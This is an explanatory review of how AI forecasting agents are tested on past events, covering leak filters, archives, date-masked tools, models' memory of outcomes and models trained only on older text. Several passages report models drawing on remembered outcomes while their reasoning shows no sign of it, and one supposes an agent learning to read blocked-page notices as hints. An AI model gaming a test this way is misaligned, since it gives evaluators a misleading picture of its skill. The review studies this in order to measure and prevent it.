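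A result that fails either test is removed. For a football match between Coventry and Leicester in January 2026, the first test catches a headline with the final score, and the second catches an interview from two days after the match. A cheaper model checks the search results, because there are many and they are short, while a stronger one checks the pages the agent opens. The agent isn't told when a search result has been removed, but if it tries to open a blocked page, it gets a notice that access is restricted.

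Chai and colleagues measured the effect by running five models on the same 61 questions with the filter on and off. They scored the models from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and gave harder questions more weight. They also tested the models without any tools.

| Model | No tools | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-medium | 15.1 | 33.1 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.4 | 35.0 | 69.1 |
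| GLM-5 | 11.8 | 30.9 | 67.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 12.1 | 27.1 | 60.6 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 9.8 | 22.8 | 47.8 |

Without the filter, the agents were often looking up the answers. One question asked for the highest price of Apple's shares on 23 January 2026. With the filter off, GPT-5.4-medium gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three runs. With it on, the model answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40, which are reasonable estimates from the previous day's prices. The filter lowered scores most on numerical and open-ended questions, where GPT-5.4-medium dropped from 72.0 to 22.5. On the easiest questions, which have few options and allow for lucky guesses, it fell from 80.4 to 70.0.

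A fall in scores doesn't show that the filter is accurate, though, because a filter that blocked everything would also lower them. To check its accuracy, Chai and colleagues labelled 150 search outputs and 150 opened pages by hand without seeing the filter's decisions. Among the opened pages, the filter caught all 41 leaks but also blocked 14 of the 109 safe pages. Among the search outputs, it missed 2 of 26 leaks and blocked 4 of 124 safe outputs.

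Either kind of error changes what the test measures. One of the missed leaks revealed which film would top a weekly box-office chart in March 2026. The search result was labelled with a 2019 date, but its snippet covered the weekend of 13–15 March 2026 and listed *Hoppers* first, so an agent that saw it could copy the correct answer instead of forecasting. There were two misses in 150 outputs. If misses were spread evenly at that rate, an agent that made 20 searches on a question would see at least one about 24% of the time. They probably cluster on certain questions instead, and two cases are too few for a firm estimate.

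The filter can also block pages it should let through. Two days before the Oscar nominations, *Variety* published its final predictions and listed *Bugonia* for Best Picture. The filter withheld the article because it strongly implied the correct answer, although anyone could have read it at the time. The agent found similar predictions elsewhere. Chai and colleagues prefer to block when in doubt because they think a missed leak ruins a forecast, while a blocked page only makes the agent search more.

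That argument works for the Oscars, which dozens of outlets cover, but an obscure regulatory decision might have only one good article. The filter's errors are also biased. Because it has access to the answer, it is more likely to withhold a preview that turned out to be right than one that turned out to be wrong. The remaining evidence is therefore skewed against the correct answer, which makes the test harder than real forecasting was.

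The notice about restricted access could have the opposite effect. Suppose the filter blocks 25% of articles predicting a nomination if the film is later nominated, and 5% if it isn't. An agent that starts with a 50% estimate of the chance of a nomination and has one such article blocked could infer that the chance is 83%. An agent being tested once is unlikely to work this out, but one rewarded over thousands of replays might learn to treat blocked pages as a hint.

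About one in eight safe pages was blocked, so over-blocking probably explains only a small part of GPT-5.4-medium's 31-point fall. The comparison is good evidence that open search lets a model look up answers instead of forecasting them, but weaker evidence that the model would have scored 33.1 at the time.

Wang and colleagues try to avoid the tilt by giving their filter neither the question nor the answer. The filter checks only whether the text of a page was public before the forecast date. It first ignores leftover sidebars and live panels, so that an old article isn't withheld because of a new headline beside it. If any later information remains, it withholds the whole page, because the sentences around a deleted passage can still reveal what it said. The agent never sees the search engine's own titles, dates and snippets.

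The two filters also treat undated pages differently. Chai and colleagues let them through unless they reveal the answer. In one case, an agent forecasting Japan's Nikkei share index found an undated LinkedIn post with the closing value from another day and gave that value as its forecast. Wang and colleagues withhold pages whose timing is unclear, so they lose some legitimate ones. Their filter withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. When they reviewed 3,087 pages again with the model set to reason for longer, 95.7% of the decisions stayed the same, and the second review found later information in only 14 pages that had passed the first. The model's decisions are therefore consistent, but this comparison can't reveal mistakes that it makes at both settings.

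### Tools that only look live

An agent that forecasts live events usually has tools such as a news search, a page reader and a source of share prices. A developer can keep these tools and make each one return only what existed on the forecast date, instead of rebuilding the web.

Wikipedia is the easiest place to start because it stores every version of every article. For an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) built a tool that takes an article title and returns the latest version from before the forecast date. A model could call the tool up to five times per question and choose which part of the text to read. Levy found the tool slow and expensive in training, partly because Wikipedia's service limits how often a program can call it and sometimes goes down. A single encyclopedia also provides little information for most forecasts.

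ivy0's follow-up essay to the thesis describes a fuller set of tools. Search covers Wikipedia and AskNews, a news service. When the agent opens a web address, the system redirects the request to the Wayback Machine, a public archive of dated copies of web pages, without telling the agent. Share prices stop at the forecast date, as does Google Trends data, which shows how often people search for a term. ivy0 saw no sign that the model noticed it was in the past.

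This arrangement doesn't require planning a collection in advance, and it lets the agent practise with tools much like those it will use later. But how well each tool is sealed depends on the service behind it. A data service may return revised figures instead of those available at the time. Coverage is also limited, since the Wayback Machine has only the pages it happened to save. ivy0 also found that a model trained with the masked tools forecast live events better with ordinary live tools, so masking removes something useful.

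Forecast-Dojo has a simpler and more uniform set of tools, made up of the search, read and compute tools mentioned earlier. The search tool removes later articles before it ranks the rest, and the read tool checks the date again, so an agent can't open a later article by guessing its identifier.

The environment also sets the days on which each agent forecasts. If an event has n usable days, the agent forecasts on about √n of them, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 10, so an event with 25 usable days gets five forecast dates and one with 100 gets ten. Without the square root, a few long-running events would supply most of the data. The program divides the event's life into equal stretches and picks one day from each, favouring days when the market price moved or a lot of news appeared. No forecast date falls within two days of the close, because reports from those days may already reveal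 the result.

All agents then face the same dates and the same articles, which makes comparisons between them fair, but they see only English-language news. They can also read articles from the entire forecast date, while the market price used for comparison is that day's average, so they may have slightly fresher news than the traders did.

### Choosing a design

To detect small differences between agents, a developer needs the same pages and the same ranking in every run, which favours a fixed archive. Filters on the live web suit questions that depend on scattered sources, but their results are harder to reproduce because the web keeps changing. Training requires thousands of replays, so the cost of each search matters more in training than in a single test.

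| Design | What keeps later information out | Coverage | Main cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench to the Future | Pages saved before the outcome, with a date limit for each question | Thousands of web pages per question | Collection has to start before the events resolve | Same pages, but the live ranking can change |
| CC-News in FABench | Time of capture | About 20 million news pages and some Wikipedia articles | One large index that serves many questions | Same results every time |
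| Forecast-Dojo | Date assigned to each article, plus a check for leaks | About 19 million news articles | One large index and heavy screening of events | Same articles, forecast dates and tools |
| Hindcast | Creation time, checked on every request | 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments | One index, with little beyond online discussion | Same archive every time |
| Agentic Time Machine | A model that knows the answer | Most of the live web | Model calls to check search results and opened pages | Changes with the web and the filter's decisions |
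| Screened web search in FABench | A model that sees neither question nor answer | Live web, minus pages of unclear date | Model calls to review pages, and some lost evidence | Changes with the web and the filter's decisions |
| Date-masked tools | Each service returns only earlier versions or data | Wikipedia, news, saved pages and data series | Slow services, rate limits and missing pages | Good while the services keep their records unchanged |

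## What if the model already remembers what happened?

Suppose an agent with a perfect archive is forecasting as of 28 July 2020. It reads the headline "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients" and has to judge whether the news is good for the share price in the short term. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) use this case to explain memory leakage in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. An investor that day had to work out what a government loan was worth to a company whose shares had already tripled. But a later model's training data may include the next day's news that the shares had set off 20 automatic trading halts and closed 318% higher. The model can then answer correctly without reasoning about Kodak, and no filter on the archive can prevent this.

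*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) points out that later events determine the outcome of a question and also shape what people write afterwards. A model can therefore pick up the outcome from articles on other subjects, even if the question itself never appears in the training text.

Memory also affects tasks that don't look like forecasts. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) give the example of asking a model to list the risks mentioned in a company's 2007 earnings call, where managers discuss results with investors. A model that has read about the 2008 financial crisis may pick out the risks that came true. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) found this kind of hindsight in a model's predictions of companies' risks from earnings calls. According to Yan and Tang's poster *DatedGPT*, "COVID-19" appeared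 in 6.8% of the outputs based on calls from 2019, before the term existed.

### Asking for facts from memory

One way to find out what a model remembers is to ask it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, only a date and asked it for an economic figure. They also showed it the *Wall Street Journal*'s front-page headlines from a single day and asked it for the date. They compared its answers for 1990 to September 2023 with those for the following 17 months.

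| What GPT-4o had to supply | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate | Off by 0.03 points on average | Off by 0.26 points |
| US GDP growth | Off by 0.15 points | Off by 0.95 points |
| Daily close of the S&P 500 share index | Off by 0.61% | Off by 16.87% |
| Month and year of the headlines | 90.4% correct | 20.7% correct |

The GDP figure for the period after the cutoff is based on only six quarters, but the share index figure is based on 292 trading days. Recall was best for recent and prominent facts. For share prices from 2014 to the cutoff, the average error was about 3% for the largest companies and 15% for the smallest.

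Recent data in the prompt can make it hard to tell whether a model remembers an outcome or is guessing well. When the researchers supplied the index's level on the previous two days, the error for dates after the cutoff fell from 16.87% to 0.64%, close to the 0.50% error for dates before it. A model with no memory of the outcome can do this well by repeating the previous day's level. The direction of the day's move was a better test of memory. The model got it right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after.

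A model that fails to recall a fact under one prompt may still recall it under another. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore treat any measurement of recall as a lower bound on what the model remembers.

A model's memories can also be imprecise. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve Board study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for US statistics going back to the Second World War. It recalled unemployment and inflation closely but missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP. Its GDP figures looked like a mixture of the first published estimates and later revisions, regardless of which the researchers had asked for.

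Suppose statisticians first put a quarter's growth at 2% and later raise it to 3%. An agent placed between the two announcements should start from 2%, but it may remember 2.6% and not notice the error. Crane and colleagues found that the model often knew when a figure had come out but sometimes missed the date by a few days. These errors add up across all the major economic indicators, so on a typical day there was a good chance that the model believed at least one unreleased figure was already out.

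A vague memory of what happened doesn't always help a model. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) finds that confidently wrong recall pulled models' forecasts away from market prices more than missing recall did. An agent in a replay could therefore score worse because it misremembers something.

### Does familiar text make forecasts better?

Gao and colleagues test whether a model's forecasts rely on memory. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), and text from its training tends to contain fewer tokens with very low probabilities. They therefore measure a prompt's familiarity as the geometric mean of the probabilities of its least likely 20% of tokens. They then check whether the model's forecasts are more accurate when the prompt is more familiar. If so, they attribute the difference to memory.

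They ran this test on company news with Llama-3.3, an open model from Meta. When a forecast was one standard deviation more positive, the next-day share return was 0.197 percentage points higher. That difference grew by 0.077 points with each additional standard deviation of familiarity. For Llama-2, on headlines from after its release, this increase was no longer statistically significant.

*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) shows why familiarity is hard to interpret. The researchers applied the same kind of measure to documents from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. One of their models, OLMo-2, has a searchable training collection, so they could check which passages it contained. The measure mostly sorted documents by period and type. Among documents of the same type and year, it didn't separate those in the collection from the rest. Gao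 and colleagues' result could therefore partly reflect periods when headlines looked familiar and returns were easier to predict, although the weaker effect on later news supports their explanation.

Arunkumar and colleagues also question using random guessing as the baseline when testing a model for memory. They gave models the date of a quarter and asked whether the first estimate of US growth was above or below 2%. The score was the chance that a model rated a random strong quarter above a random weak one, so guessing would get 0.5. A model trained only on text up to 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024. It couldn't have known those outcomes, but its general leanings about dates and periods happened to help. A score of 0.60 on such a test therefore doesn't show that a modern model remembers the outcomes.

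For a fairer baseline, the researchers used a series of dated models, each asked only about periods after its training text ended. Together these scored 0.48, and six of the seven modern models did clearly better. But none clearly beat a small model trained through 2024, which could also have seen every outcome. When the researchers fed the models' readings of the documents into a GDP forecast, the estimated benefit of memory was a few percent, smaller than the improvements of about 9% to 13% that the test could reliably detect.

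### How much does memory improve a score?

Developers commonly compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its knowledge cutoff, and suspect leakage if it does better on the older ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can mislead. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized the outcomes. They split each set by date, and four of the five models still did significantly better on the older half. The largest gap was 0.061 on the Brier scale, measured relative to the human crowd's forecasts. The likely reason is that a model's background knowledge is more out of date a year after its cutoff than shortly after it.

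Similar scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a model isn't relying on remembered outcomes, either. Suppose it has a Brier score of 0.15 on older questions. Without its memory of the outcomes, it might have scored 0.15, 0.25 or anything up to 1. Asking more questions makes the 0.15 more precise, but finding the score it would have had without that memory requires information from outside the replay.

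Zhang and Stadie also work out how much a partial memory helps. Let H be the forecast the model would have made honestly, y the outcome, and w the strength of the memory, from 0 to 1. If the memory pulls the forecast towards the outcome, the model states

p = (1 − w)H + wy.

Its Brier score then falls from (H − y)² to (1 − w)²(H − y)². If an honest forecast gives a 30% chance to an event that then happens, its Brier score is 0.49. A memory of strength 0.5 moves the forecast to 65% and lowers the score by three quarters, to about 0.12. The formula doesn't cover memories that mislead, but it shows why even a vague sense of how things turned out can distort a test. The score improves most on outcomes that would have surprised an honest forecaster, which is where good judgment would otherwise stand out most.

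Researchers trained two copies of an open model on the same 95 million tokens, except that one copy's news-style articles about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes and the other's did not. A single article with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 articles, the gain ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest.

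In principle, a developer can estimate the inflation and add it back to the Brier score. One way is to check whether the model's scores worsen suddenly at its knowledge cutoff, since forecasting ability should fade gradually while memory of outcomes stops there. Another is to compare the model with a second one that couldn't have seen the outcomes. The second model's knowledge has to go out of date at a similar rate, or the developer will mistake ordinary background knowledge for leakage. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in Qwen3.5 when they compared it with a better-matched model, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they deliberately used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo.

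The corrections are also imprecise. In the experiment with two copies, the jump at the cutoff was 0.052, but the true average inflation was 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", and the model had learned to lean towards "no", which hurt it on later questions and made the jump look larger. In one comparison of four leading models, none showed a significant jump at its own cutoff, but the tests could reliably detect only effects of 0.05 to 0.11. A separate comparison with forecasts that related models had made in real time found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5. FutureSearch's system led the best single-model agent by only 0.010, so a correction this uncertain can't show which of two good agents is better.

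### Telling the model to forget

An easier remedy is to tell the model to ignore anything it learned after the forecast date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010, then asked whether GDP growth in each quarter was above 2.5%. When the instruction was only in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, the model was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. After its real cutoff, it was right for 40% of quarters, though there were only a handful of them.

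The results changed when Lopez-Lira and colleagues repeated the instruction in the user's message. GPT-4o then declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and got 69% of the rest right. But a lower score doesn't prove that the instruction worked, because the model may have remembered the answer and imitated a forecaster who didn't know it. The researchers prove that no one can tell which happened from the model's answers alone.

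Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) devised another check in *Fake Date Tests*. One prompt sets the date at 15 May 2005, gives the latest US interest rate, growth and inflation, and tells the model not to use knowledge from after May 2002. The model then forecasts the interest rate a year later. A second prompt has the same economic figures but sets the date at 15 February 2030. If the model follows the instruction, the two sets of forecasts should match, but none of the models passed.

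This result is strong evidence against relying on the instruction, though memory may not explain every difference. A forecaster whose knowledge stops in 2002 could reasonably be less sure about the economy of 2030 than that of 2005. The models' explanations don't help much in telling these cases apart. Kimi-K2, an open Chinese model, forecast a rate of 5.0% for May 2006 and cited only the Federal Reserve's behaviour in the 1990s. The actual rate was also 5.0%, and the match could reflect sound reasoning, memory or luck.

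The broadest test is Li, Wang and colleagues' *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), which used nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Of these, 201 had resolved before every model's cutoff and 276 after every model's cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the performance gap between them. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics, where knowledge of heavily reported events may be harder to suppress.

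The two groups contain different questions, so part of the remaining gap could come from differences in difficulty. Li and colleagues checked this with questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had training data from that period, got a Brier score of 0.136 on them, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September. On questions whose outcomes neither model could have known, DeepSeek was slightly worse. Some of its advantage on the 2024 questions may have come from knowing that autumn's news rather than the outcomes, but both are leakage in a replay set in January 2023.

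Asking the models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. When models trained specifically to reason were given the instruction, almost 99% of their reasoning contained no reference to later events, but their gap was still 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models. A developer who finds no such references in an agent's reasoning therefore has little assurance that its forecast wasn't influenced by knowledge of later events.

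This is a problem for methods that check the model's reasoning. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes TimeSPEC, which checks each claim in an answer against the forecast date and has the model write a new answer from the claims that pass. *TEMPO* (2026) trains the model to use only information available by that date, with a verifier that estimates when each piece of evidence became public. Both can catch a model that openly cites later news, but neither can show that memory didn't influence the final probability. Training a model to forget what happened leaves the same doubt as telling it to forget.

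### Hiding names and dates

A model may be unable to recall the outcome if it can't tell which company or year it is reading about. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls, but GPT-4o still identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. For Apple, it got the quarter and year right 93% of the time. Overall, it identified 66% of calls from large companies and 31% from small ones.

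In one example, GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from a text that mentioned only general matters such as production delays, a large order, and political events that had affected sales. Very short texts were harder to identify. For the largest tenth of companies, it named the right one from a single anonymized headline in 7.5% of cases, compared with 1.4% for random guessing.

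Removing more detail would protect the test better but leave less information to forecast from. This trade-off is worse for world events than for company accounts. Whether two countries will go to war depends on which countries they are, so hiding their identities changes the question.

### Using only events after the cutoff

The safest way to test an existing model is to set every forecast date after its knowledge cutoff, but this limits the forecast horizon. If the cutoff is K and the test takes place on day D, the horizon can't exceed D − K, because the outcome must be known by D.

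If a model has a cutoff of 1 January 2026 and is tested on 1 December 2026, the longest possible horizon is eleven months. With a three-month horizon, the forecast dates can span eight months, from January to the end of August. With a ten-month horizon, they all have to fall in January, so the questions draw on much of the same news.

Now suppose the developer replaces the model with one whose cutoff is 1 July 2026. On the same day in December, the longest horizon is five months, and any question that resolved before July may now test the model's memory. To compare several models on the same questions, the developer must use the latest cutoff among them. A collection such as BTF-3, with forecast dates in April and May 2026, therefore loses its value for new models even if its archive stays perfectly sealed.

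Older, weaker models allow longer-range forecasts. Early versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for example, have a training cutoff of September 2021, so by December 2026 we can check their forecasts up to five years ahead.

A developer might instead set the pretended date before the model's training cutoff and ask only about outcomes after the cutoff. The later questions in Li and colleagues' study work this way, with a pretended date of January 2023 and outcomes in 2025. Those outcomes aren't in the model's training data, but most of what happened in between may be. The nominal horizon is two years or more, but the model may have to forecast only a few months.

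The cutoff is also uncertain. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the Federal Reserve committee text in OLMo-2's training data ended in November 2022, a year before the model's official cutoff. Eliseev and Seleznev prefer to count from the day a model is released, because stated cutoffs are vague. This is safer but shortens the window. If the model with the January cutoff came out in June, its longest horizon would shrink from eleven months to six.

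Some researchers try to make up for a short window by reporting results mainly on old events and adding a few recent ones as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that a small recent sample can't detect even a substantial effect of memory. If there are enough recent events for a reliable comparison, those events should be the main test.

### Models that stop at a chosen date

The alternative is to train a model only on text up to a particular date, as the AI researcher Owain Evans proposes in his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*. A model whose training text ends in 2019 could forecast the next five years without knowing about the pandemic. Evans is especially interested in the pandemic's first year. Researchers could give the model evidence as it accumulated and see whether it anticipated the next six months, which human forecasters often got wrong. A model whose training text ends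 in 1989 could try to reinvent the web or quantum computing.

Evans sees two main obstacles. A leading model might need 50 trillion words of training text, far more than survives from most periods, and training could cost over $200 million. To produce more text, another model could rewrite genuine old documents. But a modern model might add knowledge from later periods, so Evans suggests first training a weaker model on old text to do the rewriting. To save money, developers could train a single model on text in date order and save a copy at each cutoff before continuing.

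Early dated models were small. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) warned that an ordinary model may associate "Enron" with "bankrupt", which spoils any test that takes place before the company's collapse. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) added a chat version of ChronoGPT. The ChronoGPT models each have about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and their cutoffs fall at the end of each year from 1999 to 2024.

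*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve models with yearly training-data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens of web text. Training took about 2,000 hours per model on an A100 graphics chip, or about 24,000 hours for all twelve. Because every model had the same amount of training, differences between years don't come from some models having trained for longer.

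In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. They trained it on text in date order and released a copy for each year from 2013 to 2024, much as Evans had suggested. This takes less compute than training a separate model for each year, but the later copies have had more training as well as more recent text.

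*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents the largest of these models, which has 13 billion parameters and a much earlier cutoff, with training text only from before 1931. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the model was trained on 260 billion tokens, and the developers also trained a modern model with the same design and amount of computation. The two can therefore be compared without a difference in model size.

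#### Checking that nothing later got in

Yan and colleagues tested their models' cutoffs with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. They gave their 2020 model company headlines from each quarter of 2013 to 2024. Perplexity rose steadily after 2020, as it should if the model had not seen later news, and the other models showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs. The pre-1931 model behaves similarly. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes the model's developers, who report that descriptions of historical events become more surprising to it after the cutoff, especially for events from the 1950s and 1960s.

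These checks can detect a cutoff that has failed badly, but they can't rule out a few stray documents, which would barely change an average over many headlines. Yet in Zhang and Stadie's experiment, a single article stating an outcome improved the score on that question.

The first safeguard is to train the model only on text dated before the events it will forecast. Yan and colleagues date each page by the year a crawler fetched it. A page fetched in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but it can't contain anything from 2016. Because the cutoffs are yearly, they use the previous year's model to make each year's forecasts. Historical text is harder to date, and Evans notes that metadata can contain later information. Hindsight can also affect which documents are available, since people choose what to preserve partly by what later turned out to matter.

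Knowledge of later events can also enter a model during fine-tuning. To turn a text predictor into an assistant, developers train it on questions and example answers, which usually come from modern people or modern language models. Yan and colleagues instead had a modern model write question-and-answer pairs from each year's documents. Apart from a fixed list of connecting words, every word in a pair had to come from its source document, and a program rejected pairs that broke the rule. This makes it hard for the modern model to introduce a name or event that isn't in the document, but it could still favour facts that later became important.

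Kelly and colleagues reused existing training examples, removing those that referred to events after the cutoff. This works only if the filter catches every such reference. The developers of the pre-1931 model took their examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then used a language model as a judge to improve their model's chat. If the judge is a modern model, its preferences could pass on some modern knowledge even though it writes none of the answers.

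#### How much ability is lost

Kelly and colleagues compared dated models with ordinary ones on standard multiple-choice tests. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions. Random guessing scores about 25% on either test.

| Model | Parameters | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, 2024 cutoff | 1.5 billion | 43.9% | 29.5% |
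| DatedGPT, 2024 cutoff | 1.3 billion | 53.2% | 34.7% |
| Kelly and colleagues' model, 2024 cutoff | 4 billion | 72.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B, no date limit | 4 billion | 76.0% | 54.9% |
| LLaMA-7B, no date limit | 7 billion | 76.0% | 44.3% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that removing later text reduces performance very little. The HellaSwag results support this, but on science questions their model scores almost 20 points below an ordinary model of the same size. The date limit probably isn't the main cause of that gap, because DatedGPT does about as well as ordinary models of similar size, and its 2013 version is only slightly behind its 2024 version. The larger problem is that nobody has yet spent as much on training a dated model as developers spend on a leading one.

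The chat versions of DatedGPT and of Kelly and colleagues' model score about 23% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. Both can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words of English, so a few news articles would fill that space. In a replay, they couldn't do the kind of research that agents do in Bench to the Future or Forecast-Dojo.

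He and colleagues describe the accuracy of their dated models as a conservative lower bound on what can be forecast without leakage. This bound can show that some events were predictable from earlier text, but not how well a much stronger model would have done without its memory. For now, dated models are more useful as a baseline, as in Arunkumar and colleagues' study, which used them to measure how well a model could do on the same questions without knowing the answers.

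Evans also suggests letting a dated model call on a modern one for some of its reasoning, or training a modern model with a date on every document so that it can answer as if from a chosen year. Both approaches would be more capable but bring back the risk of leakage. Larger dated models would avoid that risk. According to *Talkie*, an article about the pre-1931 model, its developers planned to release a version in summer 2026 at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They estimated that their historical collection could grow to well over a trillion tokens, perhaps enough to train a model that approaches GPT-3.5.

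## How well do agents judge events during a replay?

Agents do fairly well when they make one forecast per question, but they are much less consistent when a replay runs for weeks or months and they have to keep updating their forecasts.

### One forecast per question

The most recent large set of results comes from BTF-3, whose questions have forecast dates in late April and May 2026. Between June and August, FutureSearch ran eight single-model agents on it, along with its own system, which combines several agents' forecasts.

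| Agent | Score (lower is better) | End of training data |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's combined system | 0.116 | Varies |
| Claude Opus 5, extra-high effort | 0.120 | May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra-high effort | 0.132 | January 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 0.135 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 0.137 | February 2026 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, extra-high effort | 0.141 | Probably November 2025 |
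| Claude Sonnet 5, extra-high effort | 0.142 | January 2026 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.149 | Probably June 2025 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.149 | Probably July 2025 |

The combined system's 0.005 lead over Opus 5 on the questions both answered is statistically clear, but the gaps between Opus 4.8, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are not. The OpenAI models ran at low or medium effort and the Claude models at extra-high, so the table doesn't compare the models at their best.

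Opus 5's training data overlaps with the forecast dates, so FutureSearch checked whether the model remembered outcomes. It failed all five questions on hard-to-guess events from May, such as who won the Kentucky Derby. Its advantage over other models was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its training ended. These checks make widespread memory of outcomes unlikely but can't rule it out. FutureSearch also accepts that more recent knowledge of the spring's news may have helped Opus 5 choose better searches.

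The older BTF-2 covers October to December 2025 and has no scores for models released after early 2026. Liptay and colleagues couldn't use it to test Claude Opus 4.7 because the model had training data up to January 2026 and showed leakage. BTF-2's experiments are now more useful than its ranking of models.

### Is the skill in research or in judgment?

An agent can forecast badly because it found the wrong evidence or because it drew the wrong conclusion. To separate the two, Liptay and colleagues tested four models in two ways. In one test, each model did its own research in the archive. In the other, all four got the same research summaries and couldn't search.

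| Model | Brier score with own research | Brier score with shared summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus 4.6 led when each model did its own research, but Gemini 3.1 Pro led when all the models had the same evidence. This suggests that Opus owed its lead to better research.

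The Brier score can be split further:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + a constant.

Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. The constant depends only on how often the events happen, and the published scores imply a value of about 0.20 here. With the shared summaries, GPT-5.4's refinement rose from 0.057 to 0.068, so the summaries gave it better information than it had found itself. But its calibration error rose from 0.010 to 0.026, which more than cancelled the gain. For Grok, the two changes were about equal, so its Brier score hardly moved. Liptay and colleagues don't know why calibration got worse.

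This experiment doesn't completely separate the two skills, because a model that does its own research can look up anything it doubts, while a model reading a summary can't. The instructions can also affect the score. When Liptay and colleagues gave Gemini the same summaries with a longer prompt containing forecasting advice, its score improved from 0.141 to 0.129, a change as large as the gap between Gemini and Opus in the table. The longer prompt made no difference for Opus doing its own research.

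More recent results also suggest that finding the right evidence matters. Tao and colleagues replayed questions from September 2026, varying the model and the search service separately. Changing the search service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the spread between the models they tested. All the models were less accurate than market prices. Where a model was furthest behind the market, the researchers attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information it had missed as to information it had misread.

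### When do tools help?

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict which research will succeed. In one task, the model sees four papers from the same 2025 conference on language technology and picks the one that will be cited most. It can search a fixed folder of papers from 2021 to 2024, with their citation counts, but has no internet access. Other tasks are to predict which award a paper will get, what a professor will study next, and how well a model will do on a benchmark.

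The researchers tested eleven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They compared direct answers with answers from agents that could use tools for up to 50 steps. With tools, average accuracy rose from almost zero to about two thirds on questions about professors. It rose by about 10 percentage points on citations and barely changed on awards. On benchmark scores, the models were already close to the maximum without tools.

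However, the models that answered directly couldn't see the folder, so the comparison measures the value of the documents and the tools together. A professor's earlier papers are very helpful for predicting the next one, so it is no surprise that access to them helped. Past award winners seem much less helpful for predicting what a committee will choose. The best of the eleven models put 33.6% of 122 new papers in the correct one of four award tiers, where random guessing would get 25%.

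Most models did better when allowed more steps. Gemini 3 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 27.2% with a limit of 15 steps to 55.8% with 50. Some of that improvement came from the agent finishing the task. Of 1,759 runs that Ye and colleagues examined, 504 reached the limit without a final answer, often because the agent kept repeating the same searches.

These results are weak evidence about which ideas will last. The researchers counted citations in November 2025 for papers published that year, so they measured early attention. The paper's main text gives October 2025 as the date of the older papers' citation counts, but its appendix describes a snapshot from January. If October is right, the folder could reveal which topics became popular during 2025.

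### What do bad forecasts get wrong?

Expert human forecasters reviewed 130 of Opus 4.6's weakest forecasts on BTF-2. They found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24 and judged most of the 130 to be high quality. A good forecast can score badly when an unlikely event happens.

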